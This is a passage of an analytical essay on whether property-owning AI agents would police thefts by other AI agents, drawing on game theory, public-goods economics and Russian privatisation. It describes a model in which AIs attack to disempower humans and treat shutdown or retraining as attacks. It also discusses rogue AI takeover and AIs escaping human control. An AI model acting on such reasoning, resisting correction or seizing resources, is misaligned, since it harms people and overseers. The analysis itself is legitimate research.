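# Would AI agents that own property enforce the law against other AI agents?

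## The claim and what it assumes

Some legal scholars and philosophers propose that the law should let AI agents own property and make binding contracts. An AI agent here is a system that pursues goals over time without a human directing each step. The main reason for the proposal is human safety, since an agent with possessions has something to lose if the legal order breaks down. The proposal sometimes comes with a further claim that if many AI agents owned property, they would police one another and oppose any AI that seized what belongs to others. On this view, they would uphold the rule of law, meaning general, public rules that bind strong and weak alike, including whoever enforces them.

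Suppose fifty firms rent out computing power. Each firm is a holder, meaning an AI agent that owns property and can make legally enforceable contracts. They own servers and have money in the bank. One of them breaks into the systems of a pension fund for retired teachers and transfers the fund's servers and cash to itself. This is expropriation, the taking of another's property without consent or legal ground, whether by force, fraud or a change of rules aimed at the victim. The other forty-nine firms have lost nothing so far and must decide what to do.

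The forty-nine honest firms might simply follow the rules themselves, paying their own debts while the thief keeps the proceeds. They might also disapprove of the theft and want others to follow the rules. Or they might enforce the rules, which means accepting some loss or risk to stop, punish or undo the violation. For example, they could refuse the thief's business and lose the income, pay for a lawsuit, or disable its servers at some risk to their own. The claim about policing requires enforcement, because the pension fund gets no help if the firms only obey the rules and disapprove of the theft.

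In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) discusses a related distinction between two accounts of why people obey the law. Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who obeys only to avoid the penalty. H. L. A. Hart described people who take an "internal point of view" and use the rules as standards for judging their own conduct and everyone else's. An agent of Hart's kind would want the thief to have behaved differently, but that attitude doesn't commit the agent to spending money on enforcement. Kolt does expect AI agents to enforce law, but the examples are agents that a government authorises to look for benefit fraud, tax evasion or traffic violations. Those agents work for the state, whereas the forty-nine firms would be spending their own money.

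### From Hanson's retirement country to a bargain over rights

The idea that law could protect people from much stronger machines goes back at least to *Prefer Law to Values*, a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson (2009). Hanson asked readers to imagine choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they look for low prices, people they like and a place where nobody robs them, and they care much less about what the locals value. Humans among vastly more capable robots would be in the same position, living on the income from what they own. Hanson's condition was that the robots must keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with humans. The post does not explain who would catch a robot that broke that law. One commenter came closer to the idea of AIs policing one another, saying that fair markets have existed only where something stopped the powerful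 from cheating, and that this might happen among AIs if they were plentiful and competed with one another.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, starts from the idea that, at first glance, a creature with the power to take a human's property will do so whenever the property's value, minus the cost of stealing it, exceeds the value of anything the human would produce with it. In these terms, the policing claim is that other AI agents would raise the cost of stealing.

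*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) turns the safety argument into a game-theoretic model. Its AIs have goals that conflict with human goals, reason strategically, and are moderately powerful, meaning they could escape human control but would suffer losses in a war. The model has two players, humans and AIs. Each can either attack, which means trying to permanently disempower the other, or leave the other alone. Shutting down or retraining an AI counts as a human attack. The table gives the payoff to the side choosing the row, whether that side is humans or AIs.

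| One side's choice | The other side attacks | The other side keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Keep the peace, with no trade | 0 | 3,000 |
| Keep the peace and trade for a long time | 0 | more than 5,000 |

Only the order of the numbers matters. They reflect the assumptions that a successful attacker gains the loser's resources, that attacking is better than having to defend, and that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most.

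The first two rows describe the situation without rights, in which an AI is property and its owner may delete it at will. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 rather than 0 if the other attacks, and 5,000 rather than 3,000 if the other is peaceful. So both attack and each gets 1,000, although peace would have given each 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only combination of choices in which neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone.

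Salib and Goldstein argue that courts could enforce small contracts between humans and AIs but not a treaty, because if one side broke the treaty and won, no court would remain to hear the complaint. Under such a contract, an AI might supply a vaccine formula in return for computing time, and either party could sue if the other failed to deliver. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained more than 5,000, which is more than it would get from a single successful attack. The AI needs property rights because otherwise anyone could take its earnings.

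The figure of 1,667 rounds leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein remark that including it would in general only mean more rounds, but that is true only of a very patient agent. Let the discount factor *d*, between 0 and 1, be the value an agent places on the next round's gain relative to this round's. Trade that goes on forever is then worth 3/(1 − *d*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of rounds is enough. If a round lasts a day, the condition is mild, since the agent can discount a gain a year away by about a fifth. If a round lasts a month, it must discount that gain by less than one per cent. An impatient AI therefore has much less reason to keep the peace, although Salib and Goldstein call their numbers schematic, and richer trade would reduce the patience required.

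Adding the trading row turns the game into a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about hunters who can bring down a stag only if all of them hold their positions, so a hunter who doubts the others does better to chase a hare. Peaceful trade and mutual attack are both equilibria, because neither side gains by attacking a partner who trades or by keeping the peace when the other attacks. Which one comes about depends on what each side expects the other to do. If long-run trade is worth 10,000, keeping the peace is the better bet when the chance that the other side will do the same exceeds one in six. If trade is worth only 5,001, that chance must exceed 99.9 per cent. Salib and Goldstein think law could help even here, because granting AIs rights would signal to them that humans intend to cooperate.

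### Who enforces the bargain

None of this applies to the fifty firms, because the model treats all AIs as a single player. It therefore can't represent one AI robbing another or a third AI objecting. Salib and Goldstein suggest that treating AIs this way may be accurate, because a company could copy the first human-level AI millions of times. Copies that share goals and coordinate would act as one decision-maker, leaving no separate AI to police the others.

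Throughout the article, the human legal system enforces the law, as when a court makes the defaulting buyer pay. Salib and Goldstein later add that rights make punishment possible, since an AI that owns something can pay damages or lose a licence, but human law still imposes the penalty. They accept that neighbours in small communities who deal with one another repeatedly can settle disputes through informal norms and reputation, without courts. But they hold that formal rules become vital once dealings are complex, widespread and at arm's length, as they expect dealings in an AI economy to be. By this reasoning, private policing among AIs that own property looks like a poor replacement for courts.

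The law would have to change before anyone could test this claim. AI agents currently lack legal personhood and standing to sue, as Kolt notes, so none holds property in its own name. An AI system and everything it earns belong to the company behind it, as Salib and Goldstein explain, so an agent that buys something spends from a person's or company's account. Argentina's government has proposed a company that AI agents would own and run, but this was still only a plan when Mint published *Javier Milei's proposal of an AI-run company with no humans involved* in July 2026.

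Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) recounts a public argument about enforcement under the Argentine plan. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that prison means nothing to a machine and that no human would be left to hold accountable. President Milei answered that personhood would bring AI companies inside the legal system, where authorities could fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them. Like Salib and Goldstein, Milei relies on the state to enforce the law. Some American legislators want to prohibit AI personhood altogether. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) names five other states where similar bills have passed or are under discussion. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and the physicist Anthony Aguirre also oppose it, arguing in *The Rights Monster* (2026) that personhood for today's frontier systems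 would be unjustified and disastrous.

In *Against Coercion*, the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026) extends the argument from enforcement by humans to enforcement by AIs. Sekatskaya proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" that would make deleting a digital agent a crime and give each agent ownership of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the computing resources it needs to exist. Sekatskaya argues that a superintelligent AI with these rights would stay loyal partly because there will be many such AIs, built differently and spread over many jurisdictions, and they will want protection from one another as well as from humans. If one attempted a takeover, the remaining humans and AIs would share an interest in suppressing it. Sekatskaya calls this "mutual policing" and adds that it could succeed where humans alone would fail, because the AI enforcers could match the rogue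 AI's speed and intelligence.

Sekatskaya makes the argument in a single paragraph and gives no model of it. It is most plausible for the case it describes, a takeover, which threatens every other agent directly and so gives each its own reason to resist. The theft from the pension fund threatens the forty-nine firms only indirectly, if at all. Even if the firms share an interest in stopping the thief, each may prefer that another firm do it, and being fast enough to stop the thief doesn't give a firm a reason to try. The proposed rights also limit punishment. If deletion is a crime and an agent's ownership of its computing resources is inalienable, the police can threaten a violator with little beyond the loss of its surplus wealth. The contract could make an exception for offenders, but Sekatskaya leaves its exact terms to later debate.

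### Six premises

The claim that holders would enforce the law against other holders depends on six assumptions. Here, "defector" means an agent that expropriates others or breaks its contracts while others keep the rules.

1. Holders lose when a defector expropriates someone else. The loss might be indirect, for instance because every owner's title becomes less secure. If there is no loss at all, the forty-nine firms have no stake in what happened to the pension fund.

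2. Someone will pay to punish the defector. Security against theft is a public good: it benefits every owner, including those who contributed nothing to it. Suppose that punishing the thief costs 20 and leaves each of the forty-nine firms safer by an amount worth 2. Together they gain 98, but a firm that acts alone spends 20 to get 2.

3. The threat of punishment deters. Kolt gives two reasons for doubt. Humans may be unable to disable agents more capable than themselves, and the motives of AI agents may differ so much from those of people and companies that penalties do not move them. AI enforcers would help with the first problem and leave the second where it was.

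4. The other holders will not join the defector, and together they can beat it. A share of the pension fund's servers may be worth more to a firm than the satisfaction of returning them.

5. The protection covers the weak. The forty-nine might defend one another, whose custom they need, and let the retired teachers fend for themselves.

6. Selection does not remove the enforcers. Selection here means the growth of some kinds of agent at the expense of others through copying, funding, hiring or accumulated wealth. A firm that spends 20 on punishing a thief has 20 less to spend on servers than a rival that looked away.

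The first premise is less essential than it looks. Losses would give holders a motive to pay for enforcement, but a developer could also train an agent to punish theft even when doing so leaves the agent worse off, or a government could hire one. The fifth premise matters most to humans, because the other five could all hold among the powerful while the pension fund never recovered its stolen money.

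All six also assume that the forty-nine firms decide separately. Sekatskaya leaves open how to count digital agents that can copy themselves. Kolt expects agents that draft and apply law to run on a few base models, so agents that look different could act in highly correlated ways. If most of the forty-nine firms run on the same model as the thief, whatever led the thief to rob the fund may also influence them.

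## Why an owner might mind a theft from someone else

*The case for AI property rights* (Guive Assadi, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the theft from the pension fund might hurt the other forty-nine firms. Most of the essay is about whether AIs would expropriate humans, but its reasoning applies to any owner who watches another owner lose everything.

### The fear of being next

Assadi argues that a successful expropriation harms other owners in two ways. It makes further expropriations more likely, so each owner has to worry about becoming the next target. It also leaves even owners who are never robbed with less to buy, because people who expect to lose what they produce stop working and investing. If a coalition of superhuman AIs took everything humans own, each member would have to wonder whether the others would turn on it. Assadi thinks this worry would make the coalition unattractive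 even if the humans were easy to defeat.

Assadi treats secure property as the focal point of a coordination game, meaning an arrangement that people stick to because they expect everyone else to. On this view, humans who did no useful work and lived on income from their property would still be safe, because robbing them would unsettle the arrangement for everyone. The AIs don't need to like humans, share their values or trade with them, whereas Salib and Goldstein's AIs keep the peace for the sake of trade.

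Assadi argues that AIs could find it useful to respect property even if they lack a human instinct for it. This draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of hunter-gatherers, who obliged a successful hunter to hand over the meat and occasionally murdered skilled hunters who were too stingy. If people lived like that for most of their history, they probably tolerate large private fortunes because doing so is useful, not by instinct. The argument needs several AIs of comparable strength, because an AI that could defeat everyone else alone would have no reason to fear being the next victim. Assadi also considers groups of AIs that might agree to respect only one another's property.

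In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Matthew Barnett gives a simpler reason for AIs to support a legal system, which is that they would do well under it. Barnett imagines an AI of roughly human ability that wants only as many paperclips as possible. Theft and fraud are poor strategies for it because the authorities might imprison or deactivate it, and then it would get no more paperclips. If it can own property and trade, it can buy them instead. Barnett thinks the vast majority of possible agents are like this, and that agents who value stealing for its own sake are rare.

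A commenter on the post objected that whatever the law forbids, an AI that wants it will look for a sneaky way to get it. Giving AIs property rights changes what they can get legally, but they would still have reason to look for ways around the law. Barnett replied that humans also want different things and mostly live together peacefully, and that lawmakers can write the law so that few agents gain by breaking it.

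Barnett's argument, even if it is right, explains only why an owner would obey the law and want the legal system to survive. Legal systems survive thefts every day, so an owner could want the system to survive and still not care about a theft from the pension fund. The reason to care about a particular theft has to come from the fear Assadi describes, that the owner could be the next victim.

### Alaska and War Communism

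Assadi's main example is Alaska. The state has about a trillion dollars of wealth, excluding federal property, and the other forty-nine states could take it. They could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of all rights, and they would easily win a war if Alaska fought back. Assadi accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks the biggest reason they leave Alaska alone is that taking everything from one state would destroy trust in property and cause an economic catastrophe.

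If a trillion dollars were expropriated and divided among the other 340 million or so Americans, each would get about $3,000. Those Americans own assets worth roughly $150 trillion, so they would end up poorer overall if the expropriation reduced the value of those assets by 0.7 per cent or more.

It is hard to tell from this example, though, whether fear for their own property is what restrains the other states. The law, sympathy, habit and the cost of a war also discourage such a theft, and no group of states has tried it. They would also gain very little compared with what they already own. AIs that owned very little in a world where humans owned almost everything would be in the opposite position, with a lot to gain and little of their own to risk.

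Expropriation did happen under War Communism. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and eliminated private trade. Trotsky later recalled Lenin predicting that within half a year socialism would rule and Russia would be the greatest state in the world. Instead the economy collapsed, and Lenin retreated from these policies within a few years.

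This is decent evidence that people produce less when they expect to lose what they make, though the First World War and a civil war also damaged the economy in the same years. But it is of little use for judging the effect of a single theft. The forty-nine firms have seen one robbery and have to guess whether they will be next, which owners in Russia didn't have to do because the Bolsheviks took property from almost everyone under an announced policy.

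Assadi also mentions Martin Niemöller, the German pastor known for the lines about staying silent while the Nazis came for other people. Niemöller at first supported Hitler and had no objection to discrimination against Jews. He became a dissident when the regime turned on Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. Assadi concludes that people should protect others' rights in order to protect their own. But Niemöller learned this only after watching the early violations without feeling threatened, and an AI owner could do the same.

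### What the fear is worth

Suppose each firm owns an asset that brings in 5 a year for ever, and discounts future income at 5 per cent a year. The asset is worth 5/0.05 = 100. Now suppose there is also a risk *h* each year of losing the asset completely. The further away a payment is, the less likely the owner is to be around to collect it, and this has the same effect as adding *h* to the discount rate. The asset is now worth

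5 / (0.05 + *h*).

If the theft from the pension fund raises *h* from 0 to 1 per cent, the value of each asset falls from 100 to 5/0.06 = 83.3. Each asset's owner loses 16.7, even though it still has all its servers. Fifty such owners together lose about 833.

| Rise in yearly risk | Value of the asset | Loss to each owner | Loss to fifty owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.8 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 98.0 | 2.0 | 98 |
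| 1% | 83.3 | 16.7 | 833 |
| 5% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 2,500 |

The result therefore depends on how much the risk actually rises. A yearly risk of 1 per cent means that, among fifty owners, one loses everything about every two years. One robbery is weak evidence for a risk that high. In an economy with ten thousand owners, one such robbery a year is a risk of 0.01 per cent, which costs each owner 0.2. The earlier example, in which punishing the thief was worth 2 to each firm, corresponds to a rise of about 0.1 per cent. In the Alaska example, the prize is so small that a rise of about one in 3,000 would be enough to make the expropriation a bad deal for the other states.

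If the thief got in through a flaw in software that only the pension fund used, the other firms are about as safe as before. If they all use the same software, they are in serious danger until they fix it, but perhaps not for long. A risk of 1 per cent that lasts for only one year costs each owner about 1, compared with 16.7 if it lasts for ever. The lasting damage comes if everyone can see who robbed the fund and neither the courts nor anyone else acts, because other would-be thieves then have less to fear.

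The loss also depends on the owner. A patient owner, with a discount rate of 1 per cent, values the same asset at 500, and a 1 per cent yearly risk of theft halves that value. An impatient owner, with a discount rate of 20 per cent, loses less than a twentieth. Owners who already face a risk of theft also lose less. If the yearly risk is already 5 per cent, an extra percentage point lowers the asset's value from 50 to 45.5. The fear of being next is therefore weakest where theft is already common, which is where the pension fund most needs help.

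These figures leave out Assadi's other cost, that there will be less to buy. If other firms produce less because they are afraid, an income of 5 a year buys fewer chips and less electricity. This would hurt a firm that buys most of what it uses more than one with its own factories and power plants. A single theft probably has little such effect unless it is enormous or the start of a series.

*Endogenous Property Rights*, by the economists Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin, makes a related argument to Assadi's in formal terms. It distinguishes two ways property can be secure. Some owners have a formal power to veto any redistribution that would hurt them. Owners without a veto can still be safe if they have reason to protect one another. Surprisingly, giving more owners a veto, or requiring a larger majority for redistribution, may make property less secure overall.

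Suppose there is one large owner and three small owners, A, B and C, who have 10 each. A redistribution requires only the agreement of the large owner and any one small owner. The large owner offers A an extra 1 for agreeing to take everything from C. A should refuse, because once C has nothing, it will agree to almost any deal that gives it something, and the next deal could take everything from A.

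If a stricter rule requires the large owner to get the agreement of two small owners, A and B can safely agree to rob C, because any later attack on either of them would need the other's vote. A has reason to stay loyal, since betraying B would leave A as the only small owner with anything worth taking. Fear of being next did protect C under the looser rule, but only because A couldn't find a smaller group to be safe in. Refusing to help also cost A only the bribe, whereas punishing a thief costs money, which leaves the question of who would pay.

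### Owners who gain from weak law

Konstantin Sonin's *Why the Rich May Favor Poor Protection of Property Rights* (2002) describes an economy in which rich owners can gain from insecure property, whereas Assadi assumes that insecurity is bad for every owner. When the state protects property badly, owners buy their own protection, such as guards, lawyers or friendly officials. The guards and officials can also help them take other people's property, and rich owners can afford more of them.

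In Sonin's model, each owner divides its wealth between current consumption, productive capital *k* and protection *h*, which produces nothing. Capital then changes hands, and each owner's final share of the total is proportional to *k* × *h*^θ. The number θ measures how badly the state protects property. When θ is 0, everyone keeps their own capital regardless of what they spend on protection. When θ is higher, owners who spend more on protection take capital from those who spend less.

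Suppose ninety small owners have 1 unit of wealth each and one large owner has 10. For simplicity, assume that output is proportional to capital and that owners care equally about consumption now and later. With full legal protection, each owner consumes half their wealth and invests the rest. Total productive capital is then 50, of which the large owner has 5.

With θ at 0.5, each owner consumes 40 per cent, invests 40 per cent and spends 20 per cent on protection. Total productive capital falls to 40, so the economy is poorer. But the large owner's capital more than doubles, to 10.4, while each small owner's falls from 0.5 to 0.33. The large owner consumes less at first, 4 instead of 5, but still ends up much better off.

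Sonin proves that richer owners in this model prefer weaker public protection, and that all owners below a certain level of wealth want full protection. If the rich have enough political influence, the economy can get stuck with weak law, high inequality and slow growth. The owners who decide policy want better protection when technology is more productive and when they care more about the future. Sonin also notes that the owners who benefit from weak law still have to protect themselves from each other.

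An owner that is good at finding security flaws in its own servers is also good at finding them in other people's, which is a serious problem for the claim that AI owners would object to theft. If one of the forty-nine firms has much better security than the rest, it may see the robbery of the pension fund as a sign that its skills are about to become more valuable.

*After the Big Bang* (Hoff and Stiglitz, 2004) shows that weak law can persist even when every owner would do better under strong law. In its model, each owner either builds value by investing in its firm or strips assets by moving money out and letting the equipment deteriorate. Owners who build value support the rule of law because they need enforceable contracts, while those who strip assets don't need it and may obstruct it. The rule of law becomes less likely as more owners strip assets.

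In their worked example, building yields 1 under the rule of law and 1/4 without it. Stripping yields between 0 and 1, depending on the owner's talent for it, and owners are spread evenly across that range. If a fraction *x* of owners strip, the rule of law is established with probability (1 − *x*)².

If everyone builds, the rule of law is certain and nobody has a reason to strip. But if a tenth of the owners start stripping, the chance of the rule of law falls to 81 per cent and building pays about 0.86 on average. The 14 per cent of owners who can get more than that by stripping will do so. That lowers the chance further, so more owners strip, until two-thirds of them are stripping and the chance of the rule of law is one in nine. All of the owners would have been better off building under the rule of law.

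Each owner in this scenario acts rationally, taking the others' behaviour as given and ignoring how its own choices affect theirs. An owner that expects the law to fail also has little reason to mind when someone else is robbed, because it plans to withdraw its money before it can be robbed itself.

### Russia as a test

Russia's mass privatisation in the 1990s was the closest thing to a real test of whether new owners demand law. While the programme was under way, Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny predicted in *Privatizing Russia* (1993) that it would create a constituency of "owner-taxpayers" who would oppose government interference in the economy because it raised their taxes and reduced their profits. The three economists didn't think privatisation was enough by itself, and also wanted competition, active shareholders and an end to politicians deciding which firms got credit.

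*The Transition from Communism* (Hoff and Stiglitz, 2004) lists a later book by the same three economists among the works arguing that the new owners would become a constituency for the rule of law. This is a bigger claim, because an owner can want officials to leave its own firm alone without wanting courts that would also protect its competitors and minority shareholders.

By July 1994 the Russian government had turned 14,000 medium and large state enterprises, about 70 per cent of the country's industry, into joint-stock companies. Managers controlled most of the employee-owned firms, because workers and outsiders each held only a small stake. In 1995 and 1996 Russia passed laws to protect shareholders, but it hardly enforced them. Hoff and Stiglitz report that more than 15 to 20 billion dollars a year, or about 5 per cent of GDP, left the country between 1995 and 2001. In a 1999 survey,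 three-quarters of firms in Russia, Kyrgyzstan, Moldova and Ukraine said they didn't trust the legal system to uphold their contract and property rights.

Hoff and Stiglitz think open capital markets made things worse. An owner could strip the assets of a firm in Russia, where the law was weak, and keep the proceeds in a country where the law was strong. Such an owner wants secure property but doesn't need Russia to provide it.

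Sonin gives an example of how insecure property was even for powerful owners. The Alpha group bought 40 per cent of the oil company TNK at an auction, then spent two years in court trying to take control of one of its subsidiaries. Meanwhile, the subsidiary's managers sold all of its property, including its licences, to newly created firms. In 1997 rival groups used newspapers, broadcasters and senior officials to fight over the telecommunications company Svyazinvest, and one group announced that it was fighting for the rule of law. Sonin quotes Stiglitz's view that the oligarchs, a small group of very rich owners, asked for the rule of law only as they lost their influence in the Kremlin.

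*The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky, 2006) describes a rival view, that the oligarchs were the only people strong enough to stand up to corrupt officials and were both willing and able to lobby for market institutions. In a separate essay, Sonin wrote that the simple chain, in which owners demand property rights and so bring them about, had failed in Russia, "at least at this stage of the game".

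In *Demand for Law and the Security of Property Rights*, Gans-Morse (2017) found that Russian firms brought about 200,000 cases to the commercial courts in 1994 and more than a million in 2010. Violence fell over roughly the same period. In a 1997 survey, about two in five firms reported extortion or threats "sometimes" or "often", compared with fewer than one in twenty in Gans-Morse's own survey of 301 firms in 2010. The number of violations that firms reported fell between 2000 and 2007, which suggests that the rise in court cases was not just due to more disputes. In the 2010 survey, 54 per cent of firms said they were more willing to go to court than ten years earlier, while 6 per cent said they were less willing.

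Better courts explain only part of this. Firms' opinions of the courts improved only slightly between 1999 and 2005, and officials became more predatory. Gans-Morse puts more weight on changes in the firms. In the 1990s many firms hid income from the tax authorities and avoided court in case a judge looked at their books. As more of them paid their taxes, they had less to hide. Fights over who owned the privatised companies also died down, leaving owners who wanted long-term profits and had more to lose from violence. Each change made firms more confident that other firms would use the law, which gave them more reason to use it too.

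Gans-Morse models how this could happen without any improvement in the courts. Two firms dispute an asset, and each uses either law or force. If only one uses force, that firm wins unless the state catches it and returns the asset. Using the law also has a cost, such as the risk of exposing unpaid taxes. In the table, the asset is worth 100, the courts deliver 65 per cent of its value before that cost, force delivers 30 per cent, and the state catches one in five firms that use force. Only the cost of using the law changes from row to row.

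| Cost of using the law (% of the asset's value) | Payoffs if the rival uses law | Payoffs if the rival uses force | What firms do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | law 22.5, force 24 | law 9, force 12 | All use force |
| 10 | law 27.5, force 24 | law 11, force 12 | Each does best by copying the others |
| 4 | law 30.5, force 24 | law 12.2, force 12 | All use law |

In the middle row, a firm does better by using the law if it expects more than about 22 per cent of other firms to do the same. Whether the economy is lawful or violent then depends on what firms expect of each other, as with Assadi's focal point.

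The Russian evidence partly supports Assadi. Owners eventually turned to the law, even though the courts were mediocre. Gans-Morse suggests that the 2003 arrest of Mikhail Khodorkovsky, then Russia's richest man, may have encouraged lower-level officials to attack other businesses, which would be an example of the contagion Assadi describes. But firms went to court over their own debts and buildings. Although their cases may have made the courts stronger for everyone, the firms were not spending money to help strangers recover stolen property.

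The law Russian owners got also left them exposed to the state, though they could use it to settle disputes with each other. Gans-Morse cites research finding that Russian courts handled ordinary cases according to the law, while people in power could manipulate the cases they cared about. By some estimates, about 110,000 businesspeople were in prison for "economic crimes" in 2013.

### Would AI owners be like Russian owners?

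In one important way, AI owners would start from a better position than Russia's did. Russia created private owners before it had courts that could protect them, and Hoff and Stiglitz's model also begins without the rule of law, whereas Assadi wants AIs to join a legal system that already works. If AIs got their property through wages and trade, they would also have less to fear from a judge than the many Russian owners who got theirs cheaply through political connections.

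But AI property would be new, and at first nobody would know whether courts could enforce a judgment against an AI that didn't want to comply. The first big theft might therefore change owners' estimate of the risk much more than an ordinary burglary would. This strengthens the fear of being next and makes a slide into asset stripping easier to start.

An AI with something to hide would avoid the courts, as a Russian firm with two sets of books does. It might be running illegal copies of itself, or keeping its money in a human's name because the law doesn't recognise its ownership. Legal recognition would remove some of these reasons to avoid the courts, which is an argument for AI property rights that doesn't depend on owners fearing they will be robbed next.

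AIs might also find it easier to leave a country. A Russian manager could send money abroad but not a steel mill, while an AI could send its money and possibly a copy of itself. If it expected the law to fail in one country, it could strip its assets there and start again elsewhere. An AI that owned data centres and power plants would have more reason to stay and defend the law than one whose wealth was mostly cash and software.

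AIs don't age, so they might care more about distant income than human owners do, which would make secure property more valuable to them in both Sonin's model and the asset calculation. But an AI that expects its developer to replace it with a newer model next year may care very little about what happens after that. Such an AI has the same reason to take what it can as a manager who expects to lose the firm.

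The biggest difference may be that developers can shape what AI owners want. Hoff and Stiglitz find that if some owners always support the rule of law, whatever their private interests, more of the other owners support it too. In the worked example above, suppose a fifth of owners always build and always support the law, and that they have the same mix of talents as everyone else. The share of owners who strip then falls from two-thirds to one-third, and the chance of the rule of law rises from one in nine to four in nine. If a third of owners are like this, nobody strips. Developers might be able to train that many AIs to support the law, although in this model supporting it requires only a vote.

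## Who would pay to punish

Punishing a thief usually costs more than casting a vote. In the earlier asset calculation, a 1 per cent yearly risk of theft cost each of fifty owners 16.7 and the group about 833. Suppose punishing the thief would remove this risk and cost 100 in lawyers, security work and lost business. The group would gain about 733, but an owner acting alone would spend 100 to save 16.7, so none would act.

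### Shares of the gain

The economist Mancur Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people with a shared interest may not act on it, even if they are all rational, agree on what they want and know how to get it. Security against theft is a public good (Olson's term is "collective good"), so each member would like the others to pay for it. Olson points out that no major state in modern history has funded itself through voluntary contributions, even though states can draw on patriotism, a common culture and everyone's need for order.

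A member will still pay to punish alone if its share of the gain is large enough. If punishing costs *C* and is worth *V* to the whole group, that share, *F*, must be greater than *C*/*V*. In the example, *C*/*V* is 100/833, or 12 per cent, and each of the fifty owners gets only 2 per cent. If eight owners split the same total wealth equally, each would get 12.5 per cent and could act alone at a small profit. With nine owners, acting alone would lose money.

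Owners that keep the rules and pay their debts but leave the punishing to others are engaged in what economists call second-order free-riding. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2013) point out in *The evolution of sanctioning institutions* that a system of sanctions is itself a common good that people can exploit. A penalty for owners that fail to punish doesn't solve the problem by itself, because someone has to pay to impose that penalty too.

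Someone is more likely to pay for punishment when wealth is concentrated. An owner with 30 per cent of the wealth loses 250 from the theft, so it gains 150 by paying 100 for the punishment. The remaining owners get back 583 between them and pay nothing. Olson calls this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The large owner still does less than the group would want. If spending another 60 to catch the thief's accomplices would be worth 150 to all the owners together, the large owner's share would be only 45, so it would pay to punish only the thief.

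The large owner also decides which thefts to punish, which is far from the rule of law. If a thief uses a flaw in software that only small owners run, the large owner loses nothing and has no reason to act, even if the small owners lose 583. If the large owner is itself the thief, no small owner would gain enough to act against it alone. And a large owner with better protection than its neighbours, like the rich owners in Sonin's model, may prefer to leave the law weak.

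Olson thought that a group with no dominant member, but small enough for members to notice who had paid, might or might not fund a shared benefit. A market of fifty AI firms might be like this, because the firms could easily publish every contribution. Olson treats negotiation as a separate obstacle that grows with the size of the group, but it might also be much easier for software than for people. Even if everyone can see that an owner hasn't paid, though, the owner still saves money unless the others do something about it.

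The owners might try a contract under which each pays 2, but only if all fifty sign. If one refuses, every owner, including the one that refused, loses the 14.7 it would have gained. Olson considered a plan of this kind and rejected it. Any owner could hold out for a bribe, because its refusal would cost the other forty-nine about 719 in total. If the contract needs only forty signatures, every owner would rather be one of the ten that don't sign.

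Olson may be too pessimistic about agents that can commit to a single offer with a deadline, because an owner then gains nothing by holding out. But if the contract needs every owner's signature, any owner secretly working with the thief can veto it.

### When one punisher is enough

Each of the eight equal owners could profit by spending 100 to punish the thief and save 104, but would profit much more if another owner spent the 100. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed games like this, in which one volunteer is enough to give everyone the benefit. An owner should act only if nobody else will. Diekmann connects the game with what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, where each bystander to an emergency leaves it to the others to help.

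Let *c* be the cost of acting, *b* the benefit to each owner and *N* the number of owners. Suppose they can't communicate, and each holds back with the same probability *q*. An owner that acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. An owner that holds back gets *b* unless all the others hold back too, so on average it gets *b*(1 − *q*^(*N*−1)). In equilibrium these must be equal, because otherwise every owner would switch to whichever was better. It follows that *q*^(*N*−1) = *c*/*b*, and the chance that nobody acts is

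*q*^*N* = (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)).

| Number of owners | Chance that a given owner acts, if *c*/*b* = 0.5 | Chance that nobody acts, if *c*/*b* = 0.5 | Chance that nobody acts, if *c*/*b* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 1% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% | 6% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% | 8% |
| 50 | 1.4% | 49% | 10% |

The thief is more likely to go unpunished when there are more owners, but going from ten owners to fifty makes little difference. The cost of punishing relative to its benefit to each owner, *c*/*b*, matters far more. For the eight owners this ratio is 0.96, and the chance that nobody acts is about 95 per cent. If the ratio is 0.1, somebody acts at least 90 per cent of the time, however many owners there are. Even then, each owner does no better on average than if it had always paid to punish the thief.

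Diekmann (1993) lists punishing a norm violation among the examples of the volunteer's dilemma, and extends the analysis to players with unequal stakes. Oddly, the player with more at stake is then less likely to act. Suppose punishing costs 100, and either of two owners could do it at a profit, one saving 250 and the other 125. The smaller owner is indifferent between acting and holding back only if the larger one holds back with probability 100/125, or 80 per cent. The larger owner is indifferent only if the smaller one holds back with probability 100/250, or 40 per cent. When both are indifferent, the larger owner therefore acts with a probability of 20 per cent and the smaller one with a probability of 60 per cent.

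That is hard to believe as a prediction. The game also has equilibria in which one owner always acts and the rest never do, and the owner with the most to lose is the obvious one to act. Diekmann notes that players usually can't reach these equilibria without coordination, but AI firms could coordinate by drawing lots. Among the eight equal owners, the one that lost the draw would have good reason to act, since it would spend 100 to save 104 and would know that nobody else would do it. Among the fifty, the loser would not act, because it would save only 16.7.

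People also do better than these models suggest. *Let George Do It*, a paper on the volunteer's dilemma, remarks that it is easy to find large groups that have overcome free-riding. Many of them have done so through what Olson calls selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed.

### A common fund

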